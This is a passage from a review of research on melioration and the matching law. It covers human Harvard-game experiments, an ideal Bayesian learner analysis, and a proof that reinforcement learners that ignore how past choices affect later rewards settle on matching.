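One explanation for animals' impatience is that delayed food may never arrive, because a rival may steal it or a predator may interrupt the meal. If interruptions happen at a constant rate, they justify exponential discounting, but the rate would have to be extremely high to match laboratory behaviour. Carter and colleagues cite an estimate that food lost 75% of its value to pigeons in the first second of delay, which would require about 1.4 interruptions per second. Henly, Ostdiek and colleagues (2008), in *The discounting-by-interruptions hypothesis*, varied the frequency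 and length of interruptions for captive blue jays, and the jays' choices did not support the hypothesis.

Patch foraging is a more promising explanation. A woodpecker that leaves a tree has to fly to another and start searching again before it eats, so the delay it would otherwise neglect comes before its next food. If it spends t seconds on each tree, gets g(t) units of food there and flies for τ seconds between trees, its overall rate of food intake is g(t)/(τ + t). Longer flights make it worth searching each tree more thoroughly, and Stevens and Stephens report strong evidence from many species that animals stay longer in a patch when travel takes longer.

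Animals foraging in patches often stay too long as the food runs down, an error that Kane and colleagues (2019) describe as a bias towards immediately available rewards. Rats leave earlier if each reward in the patch comes after an extra delay, and a model that discounts future rewards explains their behaviour best. So discounting probably contributes to some short-sighted choices, even if it isn't needed to explain all of them.

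Preferring early information can also help an animal get more food outside the laboratory, because it can usually leave once it learns there is no food. Suppose a bird takes s seconds to find each new opportunity and can abandon the 20% option as soon as it sees the signal for no food. It then waits the full 10 seconds on only one visit in five, or 2 seconds per visit on average, so its rate of reward is 0.2/(s + 2) per second. The 50% option gives no usable warning, so the bird waits 10 seconds on every visit and its rate is 0.5/(s + 10). The 20% option is better whenever s is below about 3.3 seconds. In the laboratory task, the bird has to wait all 10 seconds even after the signal for no food, so it can't use the information.

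## Human experiments in which past choices change later rewards

Herrnstein and colleagues describe an early version of the Harvard game, from 1986, in which none of the seventeen players maximised their earnings. Unlike pigeons, people can be told the rules and can work out a strategy and stick to it, but neither advantage helped. Players earned two cents for every press of either of two keys. The wait after one key was always two seconds shorter than after the other, but the more often a player had used that quicker key in the last ten presses, the longer the wait after both keys. Pressing only the quicker key for the full ten minutes earned 67% as much as never pressing it. All but one of the players chose the quicker key more often than the other, and more than 40% chose it at least nine times out of ten.

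Later experiments changed one feature of the game at a time. The results show which conditions make people meliorate and give some evidence about whether they do so because they are too impatient to choose the better option or because they never find out that it is better.

### How many past choices count

In the 1993 experiments, players operated a "money machine" on a computer screen. Each press of the left or right arrow key dropped a coin from the hopper on that side, and either the coin's value or the time it took to fall depended on the player's recent choices. Players who always maximised typically earned about 50% more than players who always meliorated.

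Herrnstein and colleagues varied how many past choices affected the current reward. A longer span spreads the same total loss from a meliorating choice over more trials, which should make the loss harder to notice.

In the first experiment, 64 people made 150 practice choices and then 400 for money. The more often a player had recently chosen one particular hopper, the more both hoppers paid. A meliorating player would choose that hopper about 20% of the time, and a maximising player about 86%. On average, players chose it between 70% and 80% of the time when payoffs depended on the past six choices, and between 60% and 70% when they depended on the past twenty. On the paper's scale, where 0 is the meliorating share and 1 is the maximising share, the average score was 0.81 with the short span and 0.67 with the long one.

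A second experiment had only 16 players, each of whom played once with each span. The more a player used a hopper, the less its coins were worth. In the first game, the score was 0.53 with a span of six and 0.27 with a span of twenty. In the second game, the span made no difference.

The largest effect came from a version in which every coin was worth one cent and the falling time varied. Averaged over all its conditions, 64 players chose the maximising option about 58% of the time when three past choices affected the current payoff, and about 21% of the time when ten did. Even with three, people did little better than someone pressing keys at random, although each coin took about five seconds to fall and so all three choices fell within the previous 15 seconds.

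Some players in these experiments may have chosen at random. With longer spans, players differed more from one another, and a fair number divided their choices roughly evenly. A score halfway between melioration and maximisation may therefore come from a player who has learned nothing about either option.

### Waiting time, coin value and chance

Another of the 1993 experiments compared payoffs in time with payoffs in money. Let r be the share of the last ten choices that went to the meliorating option. In the time version, a coin from that option took 4r + 2 seconds to fall and a coin from the other took 4r + 4 seconds. In the money version, the meliorating option paid 1.2 − 0.6r cents and the other paid 0.9 − 0.6r cents.

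| | Time version | Money version |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate gain from one meliorating choice | 2 seconds | 0.3 cents |
| Total cost over the next ten choices | 4 seconds | 0.6 cents |
| Result of always meliorating | one coin every 6 seconds | 0.6 cents per coin |
| Result of always maximising | one coin every 4 seconds | 0.9 cents per coin |

The time and money versions pose the same problem. In both, a meliorating choice loses twice as much as it gains, and constant meliorating earns two thirds of the maximum. But the meliorating option made up 78% of players' choices in the time version and 31% in the money version. During the first game, players moved towards melioration in the time version and towards maximisation in the money version, so both patterns were at least partly learned. When the payoffs were redesigned so that the gap between the options shrank as players approached the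 meliorating share, players chose the two options about equally often, whether the payoff was time or money.

One explanation for the difference is that the money machine displayed the value of each coin as a number, whereas players had to estimate the falling times themselves. Another is impatience, since waiting for a coin to fall is unpleasant at the time. A preference for money now probably wouldn't make anyone take the coin worth 0.3 cents more, because players couldn't spend their winnings until the session was over.

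To separate these explanations, the researchers ran the time version with coins that players lost instead of gained. The timing rules stayed the same, but players now wanted coins to fall as slowly as possible. They could achieve this by repeatedly choosing the option with the shorter immediate fall, so impatience would now help them. Players chose the better option slightly more often when they were losing coins (61% against 54% with a span of three, and 26% against 15% with a span of ten), but the difference was not quite significant. Impatience played a small part at most. Most players who were losing coins under the longer span put off each loss for two seconds and lost more money as a result.

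The payoffs in all of these games were certain. *A re-examination of melioration and rational choice* (Tunney and Shanks, 2002) tested the effect of adding chance. In the first experiment, recent choices changed the size of the payoff, and people learned to maximise. In the second, recent choices changed the probability of payment instead, as in the standard Harvard game, and people meliorated. The third experiment kept the payoffs uncertain but made them negative, which reduced the bias towards melioration. In the fourth, people explored the two options without reward before the test, and they then overcame the bias.

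The first two experiments may differ because people have trouble detecting the drop in later payoffs. When payoffs vary in size, a player who keeps taking the meliorating option sees the number on the screen fall from one trial to the next. When payoffs vary in probability, the same decline shows up only as a few more trials without a payoff among many. The fourth experiment also fits this explanation, since a player in unpaid practice loses nothing by trying a long run of the option that looks worse.

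People learned to maximise in these experiments under fairly favourable conditions. *Individuals' insight into intrapersonal externalities* (Stillwell and Tunney, 2012) reports that players had around 1,000 trials in which to learn and received regular feedback comparing their results with the best possible ones.

### Telling people how the game works

If people meliorate because they don't know that doing so reduces their later rewards, telling them should help. Herrnstein and colleagues tested this with the time version of the money machine, using three groups of 12. One group received no hint. The second was told that repeatedly choosing one option might speed up or slow down the payoffs from both. The third was told which option sped up both and which slowed both down.

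| Hint | Meliorating choices in the final third of the game | Players close to maximising |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 0 of 12 |
| Later effects may exist | 73% | 1 of 12 |
| Which option has which effect | 40% | 3 of 12 |

The strong hint more than halved the share of meliorating choices, but it nearly gave away the answer, and only a quarter of the group followed it consistently. Two people in that group still meliorated at the end. The weaker hint lost some of its effect with experience. The group given it chose the meliorating option 58% of the time over the first two thirds of the game and 73% over the last third.

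In interviews after the session, some players who had ignored the instructions said they hadn't fully believed them, or that their payoffs had persuaded them otherwise. This is understandable, because every comparison between the two options appeared to contradict the hint. Other players could describe the best strategy reasonably well, even though they had chosen wrongly on more than a quarter of the final trials. In the group with no hint, the players who did worst gave the clearest explanations. They said they had tried to pick the shorter wait every time, which accurately describes melioration.

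It is hard to tell whether this failure is cognitive or motivational. Players who disbelieved the hint lacked knowledge, but players who knew the rule and broke it may have been unable to resist the quicker coin. The 1993 paper's four authors disagreed about which explanation the experiment strengthened.

Stillwell and Tunney describe two other attempts to help players, which also had limited success. In a 1996 experiment by Kudadjie-Gyamfi and Rachlin, a similar hint produced no improvement. In a 1999 experiment, Warry, Remington and Sonuga-Barke reduced the immediate advantage of the meliorating option. Players chose better than before, but were still around chance level at the end.

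### Feedback about earnings

In *Melioration Despite More Information*, Neth, Sims and Gray had 22 students play a 500-trial Harvard game with payments of three cents. One group saw a running comparison of their actual and possible earnings every 10 trials, and the other saw it every 100. The frequency made no difference, and 19 of the 22 players showed a clear bias towards the meliorating button. The two groups earned averages of $6.77 and $6.57, less than the roughly $7.50 they would have earned by pressing the buttons at random. Players also chose the maximising button less often in the last hundred trials than in the first hundred.

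The feedback every 10 trials was probably misleading. Suppose a player who has always meliorated switches completely to the maximising button. None of the last ten choices went to that button, so its chance of payment starts at zero and rises by 1/15 per trial. Over the next ten trials, the player can expect three payments, or 9 cents, whereas continuing to meliorate would have earned 10 cents. The feedback screen then shows the 9 cents beside an "optimal" 20 cents, which nobody could have earned in that block from that starting point. A player who relied on this screen could reasonably conclude that switching was a mistake.

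Neth and colleagues therefore replaced the comparison with a forecast in their 2006 experiment. Thirty students played 800 trials for payments of two cents. Every 10 trials, two of the three groups saw how much they could expect to win if they continued as they were, and how much if they always chose the maximising button from then on. The forecast covered the next 20 trials for one group and the rest of the session for the other. The calculation used the player's recent choices, so it correctly allowed for the slow start after a switch.

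| Group (10 players each) | Maximising choices | Average winnings | Players classed as maximisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 37.8% | $7.27 | 1 |
| Forecast for the next 20 trials | 46.3% | $7.81 | 2 |
| Forecast for the rest of the session | 55.2% | $8.18 | 3 |

The averages rose in the expected order, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Random pressing would have earned about $8.00, and only the third group earned more, by 18 cents.

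The individual results are more informative than the averages. The three maximisers in the group with the longest forecast chose the right button about 94% of the time, and all had found the strategy within the first 80 trials. Without them, the group's average falls to about 38%. Removing the two maximisers from the 20-trial forecast group also leaves an average of about 38%, about the same as for players who saw no forecast. So the forecasts may have helped a few people solve the game completely, but there is no sign that they helped anyone else a little. With ten players per group, the extra maximisers could also be due to luck.

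To be labelled a maximiser, a player needed only significantly more maximising choices than chance would produce, or about 55%. The one maximiser in the group without forecasts reached 59%. Another player in that group chose the maximising button almost exclusively for the last 160 trials, but had meliorated too much earlier to be counted. Players who adopted the better strategy rarely went back.

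Most players seem to have reacted mainly to recent outcomes. They tended to stay with a button after it gave a reward and to switch after it didn't, and outcomes from more than two trials back had little connection with their next choice. Neth and colleagues suggest that limited working memory is part of the reason, but they did not vary memory load in their experiment.

### Showing people their recent choices

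If memory is the difficulty, displaying the relevant past should make the game easier. In the first of the 1993 experiments, half the players saw an arrow whose position showed how they had divided their recent choices, but nobody told them what it meant. With a span of six choices, players who saw the arrow scored 0.85 on average, against 0.77 for those who did not. With a span of twenty, both groups averaged 0.67. The arrow had no statistically significant effect overall, although later papers sometimes cite it as a cue that worked.

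Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Strategies using recent feedback lead to matching or maximising behaviours*, tested 141 students in three groups of 47. The size of each score depended on the player's last 20 choices. One button gave more points than the other until it made up about three quarters of those choices, after which the other gave slightly more. A meliorating player, who picks whichever button currently gives more, would therefore settle near three quarters. Under the paper's payoff formula, such a player gets about 50 points per choice, while a player who never chooses the first button gets 168.

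The first group saw only the score from the latest choice. The second also saw up to 20 recent choices and scores in chronological order. The third saw the same record divided into two rows, one beside each button.

The chronological record did not help. Nearly 60% of players in both the first and second groups followed the meliorating strategy. In the third group, about 25% followed it and about 55% followed the best strategy. The second and third groups had the same information, so a limited memory for past events can't fully explain the failures in the second. Players in the third group could see at a glance that the scores beside one button fell with repeated use while those beside the other rose. In the chronological record, the score also changes with each switch between buttons, which makes the slower trend hard to pick out.

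These results also qualify the conclusion that people maximise when payoffs vary in size, because the scores in this game varied in size and most players without the divided record still meliorated. Learning was much harder in this game, with only 100 trials after a short warm-up and 20 past choices affecting each score. The two payoffs also converged as a player approached the meliorating share.

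Another kind of cue shows players the game's current state. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Gureckis and Love in which perceptual cues that matched the underlying state of a game called Farming on Mars helped players resist the short-term reward. In reinforcement learning terms, the cues supplied state information that players otherwise lacked.

### Impulsive choice or a failure to learn

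Researchers have often taken poor play in these games as a sign of impulsivity. Sims and colleagues list several papers that they say do so, including one by Otto, Markman and Love (2012). An impulsive player would presumably take the immediate reward even when doing so obviously lowered later rewards, so one way to test this explanation is to make that effect easier to see.

Stillwell and Tunney (2009), in *Melioration behaviour in the Harvard game is reduced by simplifying decision outcomes*, simplified the outcomes of the Harvard game by dividing the payoff into two parts. In the version they used again in 2012, one button always pays 10 points and the other always pays 5. Each choice also uses up 1 + 2p "game units", where p is the share of the last ten choices that went to the 10-point button, and the session ends when the player has used 150 units. Always taking 5 points allows 150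 choices and earns 750 points, while always taking 10 points ends the session after 53 choices, with 530 points.

As in the standard game, the best strategy is to switch near the end to the meliorating option, here the 10-point button. This strategy can earn up to 765 points. In the 2009 experiment, people learned both to take 5 points for most of the session and to make this late switch. The paper concludes that people meliorate because it is difficult to learn what makes up the payoffs, not because impulsive choice is tempting. The late switch is important evidence because someone who had only formed a habit of choosing the 5-point button would have no reason to abandon it at the right moment.

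In Stillwell and Tunney's follow-up, 49 players in one experiment and 48 in another each played eight sessions. They chose the 5-point button more often in later sessions. By the last session, most players chose it for the majority of the session and then switched towards the end. Average totals over the eight sessions were still only a little over 5,000 points in the first experiment and about 5,300 to 5,400 in the second, while taking 5 points every time would have earned 6,000.

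Between sessions, players answered questions about what would happen to imaginary players in different situations. Those who chose well generally understood that the 10-point button made game units disappear faster, but they did not understand the ten-choice rule behind this. When asked about a player already losing the maximum of three units per choice, they often predicted that another press of the 10-point button would raise the loss to 3.2. Their partly mistaken understanding was still enough for them to avoid that button.

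Answering the questions may itself have helped the players. In the second experiment, half of the players received the questions only in the last three sessions. Before then, they chose the 5-point button less often than the players who had answered questions from the start.

Half of the players in each experiment were paid according to their points and half received a fixed amount. Paying by points made no detectable difference to players' choices, which suggests that they didn't meliorate because they cared too little about the outcome. Players with fixed pay ended up knowing more about the rules, possibly because they explored more and were slower to settle into a routine.

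These results support the view that people mostly fail to learn that their choices reduce later rewards. However, the simplified game also showed players a shrinking bar of remaining units and, after every session, the maximum score they could have achieved. Everyone in the 2012 experiments played this version, so those experiments can't show how much of the improvement came from dividing the payoff.

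Studies of individual differences are less clear. *Intrapersonal Externalities* (Stillwell, 2013) found no evidence that performance in these games was related to trait impulsivity, although the title of one experiment in the same thesis reports an association. Performance did help predict who smoked, even after accounting for impulsivity and how steeply people discounted delayed rewards. Stillwell and Tunney also cite a 2002 study in which patients at drug clinics made worse choices than a comparison group. These findings suggest that the games measure something relevant to addiction that is distinct from impatience, but the correlations do not show that difficulty in learning about later costs leads people to use drugs.

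### Conditions that raise or lower melioration

Whether the people who meliorated acted irrationally depends partly on what they could have inferred from the payoffs they saw. The table covers only how their behaviour changed.

| Condition | Effect on melioration | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More past choices affect each payoff | Raises it | Found in three experiments by Herrnstein and colleagues; in the smallest, with 16 people, only in the first game |
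| Payoff is a shorter wait instead of more money | Raises it | One experiment with 44 people; no difference when the gap between the options shrank near the meliorating share |
| Payoffs vary in probability instead of size | Raises it | Found by Tunney and Shanks; but most players without a divided record meliorated with payoffs of varying size in the game used by Cheng and colleagues |
| Losses instead of gains | Lowers it | Found by Tunney and Shanks; small and not significant in the 1993 time version |
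| Unrewarded practice beforehand | Lowers it | One experiment |
| Explicit hint about later effects | Mixed | Large effect of the strongest hint, but only 12 people per group; no effect of a similar hint in a 1996 experiment |
| Feedback or forecasts about earnings | Little or no average effect | Two small experiments by Neth and colleagues, with 22 and 30 people; a few players may have benefited |
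| Arrow showing the recent division of choices | No clear effect | 64 people, who were not told what the arrow meant |
| Recent scores shown separately for each option | Lowers it | One experiment with 47 people per group; the same scores in order of time did not help |
| Immediate and later effects shown as separate quantities | Lowers it | Found by Stillwell and Tunney and again in 2012; no standard game for comparison in the 2012 experiments |
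| Pay that depends on performance | No detectable effect | Two experiments with 49 and 48 people, all playing the simplified game |
| More experience of the game | Mixed | Lowers it in some versions; raises it in the 1993 time version and in the 500-trial game |

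## What an ideal learner could infer from the same evidence

People who meliorate in the Harvard game mostly seem not to realise that their choices reduce later rewards. They may be reasoning badly, or the payments they see may not be enough evidence for anyone to work this out. To find out which, Sims and colleagues calculated what an ideal learner, with perfect memory and no limits on computation, would conclude from the same choices and payments. They found that, given what players had seen, meliorating was often the right choice for someone who wanted to earn as much as possible in the long run.

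### The experiment

Twelve undergraduates each played the 800-trial game for payments of 2 cents. They knew that their choices affected their winnings and that they could win between about $5 and $11, but nobody told them how the game worked. On average, they chose the maximising button on 46.4% of trials and earned $7.72, slightly less than the $8.00 expected from random pressing. Seven players chose the meliorating button significantly more often than chance, three favoured the maximising button, and two had no clear preference. The group's average did not change significantly during the session, although two players clearly moved towards the maximising button.

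### How the ideal learner works

The ideal learner is Bayesian. It starts with a probability for each hypothesis about the game, called the prior, and updates these probabilities after every trial. It has to work out three things:

- w, the number of past choices that affect the current payment;
- f, the rule that sorts choice histories of that length into states, so that all histories in a state pay alike;
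- θ, the probability of payment for each button in each state.

If X is the record of choices and payments so far, the updated probability of a hypothesis is

p(θ, f, w | X) ∝ p(X | θ, f, w) × p(θ | f, w) × p(f | w) × p(w).

The first factor on the right is the probability of the record if the hypothesis is true. A button that has paid S times and failed to pay F times in some state contributes θ^S × (1 − θ)^F to this probability. The other three factors are the prior. Every value of w from 0 to 10 is equally likely at first, as is every payment probability from 0 to 1.

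The sorting rule matters because there are 1,024 possible histories of ten choices, and a learner that treated each one as a separate situation would hardly ever see the same one twice. The prior therefore favours adding a history to an existing state, especially a large one, over creating a new state. With the setting Sims and colleagues used, the prior gives about 7.5 states on average. The real game has 11, one for each possible number of maximising choices among the last ten.

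### What the learner concluded

Sims and colleagues first gave the ideal learner each player's own record. For roughly the first 200 trials, the most probable hypothesis was that past choices had no effect. Even after 800 trials, the evidence did not establish that ten past choices mattered.

After 400 trials, the ideal learner estimated from each player's record the reward from 11 strategies, ranging from always meliorating to always maximising. For about half the players, it estimated that always meliorating would earn the most and always maximising the least. According to the estimates from their own records, the players who maximised least and most were both choosing almost optimally.

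Players whose records favoured maximising more strongly also maximised more over the next 100 trials, with a correlation between 0.5 and 0.9 for most of the session. This correlation is weaker support than it seems, because a player who pressed the maximising button out of habit would produce evidence in favour of maximising and also keep pressing the button.

To avoid this circularity, the researchers let 24 simulated learners make their own choices, and they also came to favour the meliorating button. Another simulated learner, which pressed the two buttons at random, needed more than 20,000 trials to conclude that maximising was better. A person would need nearly 24 hours to complete that many. When the learner chose the maximising button 75% of the time, meliorating looked even better, because the occasional meliorating press was then rewarded with an average probability of 5/6, compared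 with 1/2 for a maximising press.

### Why chance hides the effect

Suppose a player who presses at random wants to know whether the choice made three trials ago affects the current payment. The player can compare trials that came three after a maximising choice with trials that came three after a meliorating one. The true difference in the probability of payment is 1/15. Since about half of all trials pay, the standard error of the measured difference, with n trials of each kind, is

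√(0.25/n + 0.25/n) = √(0.5/n).

For the true difference to equal two standard errors,

2√(0.5/n) = 1/15, which gives n = 450.

Testing one of the ten past choices would take 900 trials in total, more than the whole game contains. Even then, the measured difference would exceed two standard errors only about half the time.

If each button paid its average amount every time, the player could see the effect by comparing two presses. The maximising button would pay 0.67 cents with five maximising choices among the last ten and 0.80 cents with six.

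In the simulations, reducing the relevant history from ten choices to five made learning about a hundred times faster, probably for two reasons. First, if the payment probabilities still cover the same range, each past choice shifts them twice as much, by 2/15, so detecting the shift takes a quarter as many trials. Second, the learner has only 32 histories to sort instead of 1,024. Multiplying these factors of 4 and 32 gives 128, though this is only a rough explanation of the speed-up. Herrnstein and colleagues found that people also did better when fewer past choices counted.

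### How much depends on the prior

In *Rational Task Analysis*, Neth, Sims and Gray (2016) developed this approach into a general method, with melioration as one of three case studies. Researchers using it specify what would count as rational and the range of possible performance before comparing people's behaviour with either. This helps prevent premature claims that people are irrational. But the standard of rationality includes a prior, and a researcher who can choose any prior can make almost any behaviour look rational.

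The ideal learner's prior makes the Harvard game very hard to learn. Before seeing any payments, the learner considers a history with ten maximising choices no more likely to share a state with a history with nine than with a history with none. It also doesn't expect payments to rise steadily with the number of maximising choices. It therefore can't use mixed histories to work out what constant maximising would pay. Under random pressing, only one trial in 1,024 follows ten maximising choices in a row, so there are only about 20 such trials in 20,000.

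A learner with a more helpful prior could do much better with the same evidence. Suppose it knows that the probability of payment rises linearly with the number of maximising choices among the last ten, but must estimate the slope and the immediate advantage of the meliorating button. After T random presses, its estimate of the net gain from choosing the maximising button has a standard error of a little over 3/√T. The true gain is 1/3 of a payment, which equals two standard errors after about 330 presses, so this learner could identify the better button before the game was half over.

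People's own expectations probably lie somewhere between these two priors. Sims and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to expect straight-line relationships with a positive slope, which would help them here. They also simulated a learner with built-in information that the number of maximising choices mattered, but not how many past choices to count. It learned faster than the original, though its errors still took several thousand trials to approach zero. Reducing these errors to near zero is a stricter test than picking the better button, because it requires accurate estimates for all 11 strategies.

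A simplifying assumption can help even if it is false. In the first experiment by Stillwell and Tunney, some players wrongly predicted that pressing the 10-point button would immediately raise the loss of game units for someone who had only recently stopped using it. These players made better choices in the next session than players who did not make this mistake. In the second experiment, the link was in the same direction but weaker, and it was not statistically significant.

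People can also do well when the task leads them to expect that their choices will change later rewards. In the three experiments of *Skilled Bandits*, players chose repeatedly among four options whose rewards grew with use. The researchers described these options as skills. Most players learned effective strategies. The description may have given them a suitable prior, but the task differed from the Harvard game in other ways.

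### Learning well and exploring well

A player can draw the right conclusions from poor evidence and still be at fault for not collecting better evidence. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that they do not directly address whether people explored the game optimally. Their simulated learners can't settle this, because calculating the best way to explore is infeasible. The learners instead used a standard rule called softmax, which gives strategy i the probability

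P(i) = e^(U(i)/τ) / Σ e^(U(j)/τ),

where U is the strategy's estimated reward per trial, τ controls how much the learner experiments, and the sum covers all 11 strategies. With τ = 0.01, a strategy that looks better by 0.05 of a payment per trial is about 150 times as likely to be chosen. The learner also selects a strategy afresh on every trial, so it has no way of deciding to try an unpromising button for a long run.

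Long runs of the same choice show how much reward each button gives when the player presses it constantly. For four ways of choosing, the table gives the expected number of trials in an 800-trial game that come right after ten identical choices in a row.

| Way of choosing | Trials after ten maximising choices | Trials after ten meliorating choices | Learning in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
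| Each button at random | 0.8 | 0.8 | Baseline |
| Maximising button 75% of the time | 45 | Almost none | Slower |
| Meliorating button 75% of the time | Almost none | 45 | Slower |
| Repeat the previous choice 75% of the time | 30 | 30 | Much faster |

Only the last method gives the learner much experience of both extremes. With it, the learner formed an accurate picture of the game within roughly the number of trials that the human players had. Sims and colleagues suggest that the players who settled on maximising may have discovered its value because they happened to repeat their choices. A learner that stayed with a button after a payment and switched after a failure learned more slowly than one that pressed at random.

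Sims and colleagues argue that nothing in the game would suggest to a sensible player that long runs of the same choice are worth trying. *Structure Learning in Human Sequential Decision-Making* makes the related general point that a learner needs a model of how rewards arise before it can judge the value of exploring. A player who believes that past choices don't affect later rewards has no reason to press one button 100 times in a row.

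The players knew they could win up to about $11, so anyone on course for $7.72 could tell that a better strategy probably existed. A player who then pressed each button 100 times in a row could expect about 65 payments from the maximising button and 37 from the other, a difference of about four standard errors. The test would take a quarter of the session, and the player would not need to know how many past choices mattered.

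Making people try both options may not be enough to get them to choose the one that is better in the long run. Warry (2000), in *Factors affecting human self-control in a local versus global choice paradigm*, used a version of the game in which players tried to minimise delays. Forced-choice training did not lead them to choose the better option more often, but a written description of the rules did.

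### Another explanation for the link with impulsivity

Otto, Markman and Love (2012) found in *Taking More, Now* that more impulsive people meliorate more, which they attributed to a preference for immediate reward. Sims and colleagues suggest that impulsive people may instead choose more erratically and so miss the benefit of long runs. Their experience would then resemble that of someone pressing at random, which makes meliorating look better, even if they care about later rewards as much as anyone else. If so, impulsive players should switch buttons more often, and the link between impulsivity and meliorating should weaken when everyone has to play in long runs. Sims and colleagues do not test these predictions.

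A genuine preference for immediate reward can also be useful under uncertainty. *Environmental uncertainty and the advantage of impulsive choice strategies* compares simulated agents in three tasks. Agents that favoured immediate rewards did better when the environment was more uncertain than expected. In one task, an agent pays to draw beads from an urn before guessing its main colour. Guessing early saves money if the beads are less informative than expected. These agents were short-sighted, but the erratic players that Sims and colleagues describe may not be.

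### Melioration without chance, or with the rules explained

Chance cannot explain melioration in deterministic games, such as the money machine of Herrnstein and colleagues and the game used by Cheng and colleagues. Players still had a lot to work out, but they did not have to separate the effect of their choices from random variation.

*High Level of Construal and Psychological Distance Reduce Melioration* uses a much simpler game with no element of chance. Button A pays N coins and button B pays N + 3, where N is the number of A presses in the last five trials. Always pressing B earns three coins per trial and always pressing A earns five. A player could discover this from a short run of each. People meliorated less when they thought about the task more abstractly or as more distant from themselves. A change of perspective adds no information about the payoffs, so a theory based only on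 the available evidence does not predict this effect. The change could still work indirectly, by making people try longer runs or attend to their overall earnings.

Explaining the rules should leave a learner even less to infer. But the simulations show that a partial explanation is not enough when payments depend on chance, so failing to maximise after a hint does not prove that someone is impulsive. Waiting times in the 1993 hint experiment were certain, so this defence is much weaker for the players there who could describe the best strategy but often did not follow it.

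*When More Means Less* (Sonuga-Barke, Remington and Warry, 1999) reports a similar result over 200 trials with rewards that varied in size. Extra information, including comparisons with other people, made players choose the larger immediate reward less often but did not eliminate the preference. The paper suggests that people may have a basic tendency to choose immediate gratification at least occasionally, even when they know better. Incomplete learning can explain much of the melioration in the standard Harvard game, but players who already know the better strategy must have some other reason for not following it.

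## Why ignoring one's effect on later rewards leads to matching

Gallistel's rats reached matching quickly and Heyman and Herrnstein's pigeons slowly, which suggests that animals may arrive at it by different processes. *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?* (Sakai and Fukai, 2008) gives a mathematical reason why different ways of learning can produce the same behaviour. It proves that learners that try to maximise average reward, but ignore how their past choices affect the reward from each option, can settle only where the matching law holds, whatever the reward schedule.

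### The missing term

Suppose a learner chooses option 1 with probability p₁ and option 2 with probability p₂, and these options pay r₁ and r₂ on average. Its average reward per choice is

R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂.

The probabilities depend on adjustable numbers inside the learner, called parameters, such as the strengths of synapses in a brain. At the maximum, a small change in any parameter w leaves R unchanged, so the derivative of R with respect to w is zero. By the product rule, this derivative is the sum of two terms:

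- a choice term, r₁(dp₁/dw) + r₂(dp₂/dw);
- a payoff term, p₁(dr₁/dw) + p₂(dr₂/dw).

The choice term is what the learner gains by choosing one option more often and the other less, if the reward from each option stays the same. The payoff term accounts for any change in those rewards. A new policy soon changes the learner's record of past choices, and in tasks like the Harvard game that record determines the reward from each option.

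Working out the payoff term requires knowing how rewards depend on past choices, which is hard to discover. Suppose the learner leaves it out and looks for parameters that make the choice term alone equal to zero. Any probability that option 1 gains, option 2 loses, so dp₂/dw = −dp₁/dw and the condition becomes

(r₁ − r₂)(dp₁/dw) = 0.

If the parameters can change p₁, this requires r₁ = r₂. With more than two options, by the same argument, every option still in use must yield the same average reward per choice, which is the matching law.

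Prelec made a related point in 1982. It is irrelevant to maximising total reward which response came just before a particular reward, and Prelec calls subjects who sort their rewards by the response that preceded them superstitious.

### A task with four payoffs

Sakai and Fukai illustrate the theorem with a task in which the chance of reward depends only on the current choice and the previous one.

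| Present choice | Chance of reward if the previous choice was 1 | Chance of reward if the previous choice was 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Option 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Consider a learner that picks option 1 with the same probability p on every trial, regardless of what it did before. Option 1 then pays 1 − p on average and option 2 pays 0.4 − 0.2p. Weighting these by how often the learner uses them gives an average reward of

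R = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(0.4 − 0.2p) = 0.4 + 0.4p − 0.8p².

Choosing option 1 instead of option 2 gains the learner 0.6 − 0.8p on the current trial. It also lowers the expected reward on the next trial by 0.2 + 0.8p. This loss is the negative of the payoff term from the derivation.

| Share of choices given to option 1 | Option 1 pays | Option 2 pays | Gain now from choosing option 1 | Loss on the next trial | Average reward |
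|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 0 |

The best share of choices for option 1 is 25%, where the immediate gain from choosing it equals the loss on the next trial. A learner that ignores the loss keeps moving towards option 1 until the gain disappears, at 75%. At that point, each choice of option 1 still lowers the expected reward on the next trial by 0.80. The learner earns 0.25 per trial, whereas choosing between the two options at random with equal probability would earn 0.40.

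An average of 0.45 is the best a learner can do if its choices are independent of one another. Strictly alternating between the options earns 1 and 0.2 in turn, for an average of 0.6, but requires the learner to remember its last choice.

### Which learning rules end up matching

Actor-critic learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, omits the payoff term when it has no state information. The actor keeps a preference for each option, and the critic keeps a running estimate of the average reward. The actor strengthens its preference for the option just chosen if the reward is above the estimate and weakens it if the reward is below. The preferences stop drifting only when every option in use yields the overall average reward.

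An actor-critic learner that started at the best mixture in the task above would move away from it. Option 1 yields 0.75 there, option 2 yields 0.35 and the average is 0.45, so the actor would choose option 1 more and more often. In Sakai and Fukai's simulations, actor-critic learning settled at the matching share. So did three other rules, one of them an implementation of melioration.

Yonatan Loewenstein and Sebastian Seung had earlier proved a similar result about synapses. *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*, a study of fruit flies, summarises their result as showing that matching is inevitable if synapses change according to the covariance between reward and neural activity. (Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be above their averages at the same time.) Maximising reward also requires taking into account the covariances between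 the present reward and earlier choices, which must cancel the covariance between the present reward and the present choice. Including more of these covariances amounts to lengthening the credit horizon.

Q-learning, another standard method, did not match. It estimates the reward per choice from each option and converts the estimates into choice probabilities, using the softmax rule in these simulations. Softmax gives options with equal estimates equal probabilities. But matching in this task means choosing option 1 three times as often as option 2 while both give the same reward per choice, so a softmax learner cannot keep matching.

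How far the learner ends up from matching depends on β, which sets how strongly softmax responds to differences between the estimates. With β = 4, choices and estimates are consistent with each other when option 1 gets about 61% of choices, for an average reward of about 0.35. This is more than matching earns, but the improvement doesn't come from foresight. With β = 32, the simulated learner eventually chose only option 2. By then option 1 would have produced a reward every time, but the learner couldn't discover this because it had stopped trying option 1.

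### What a correct state changes

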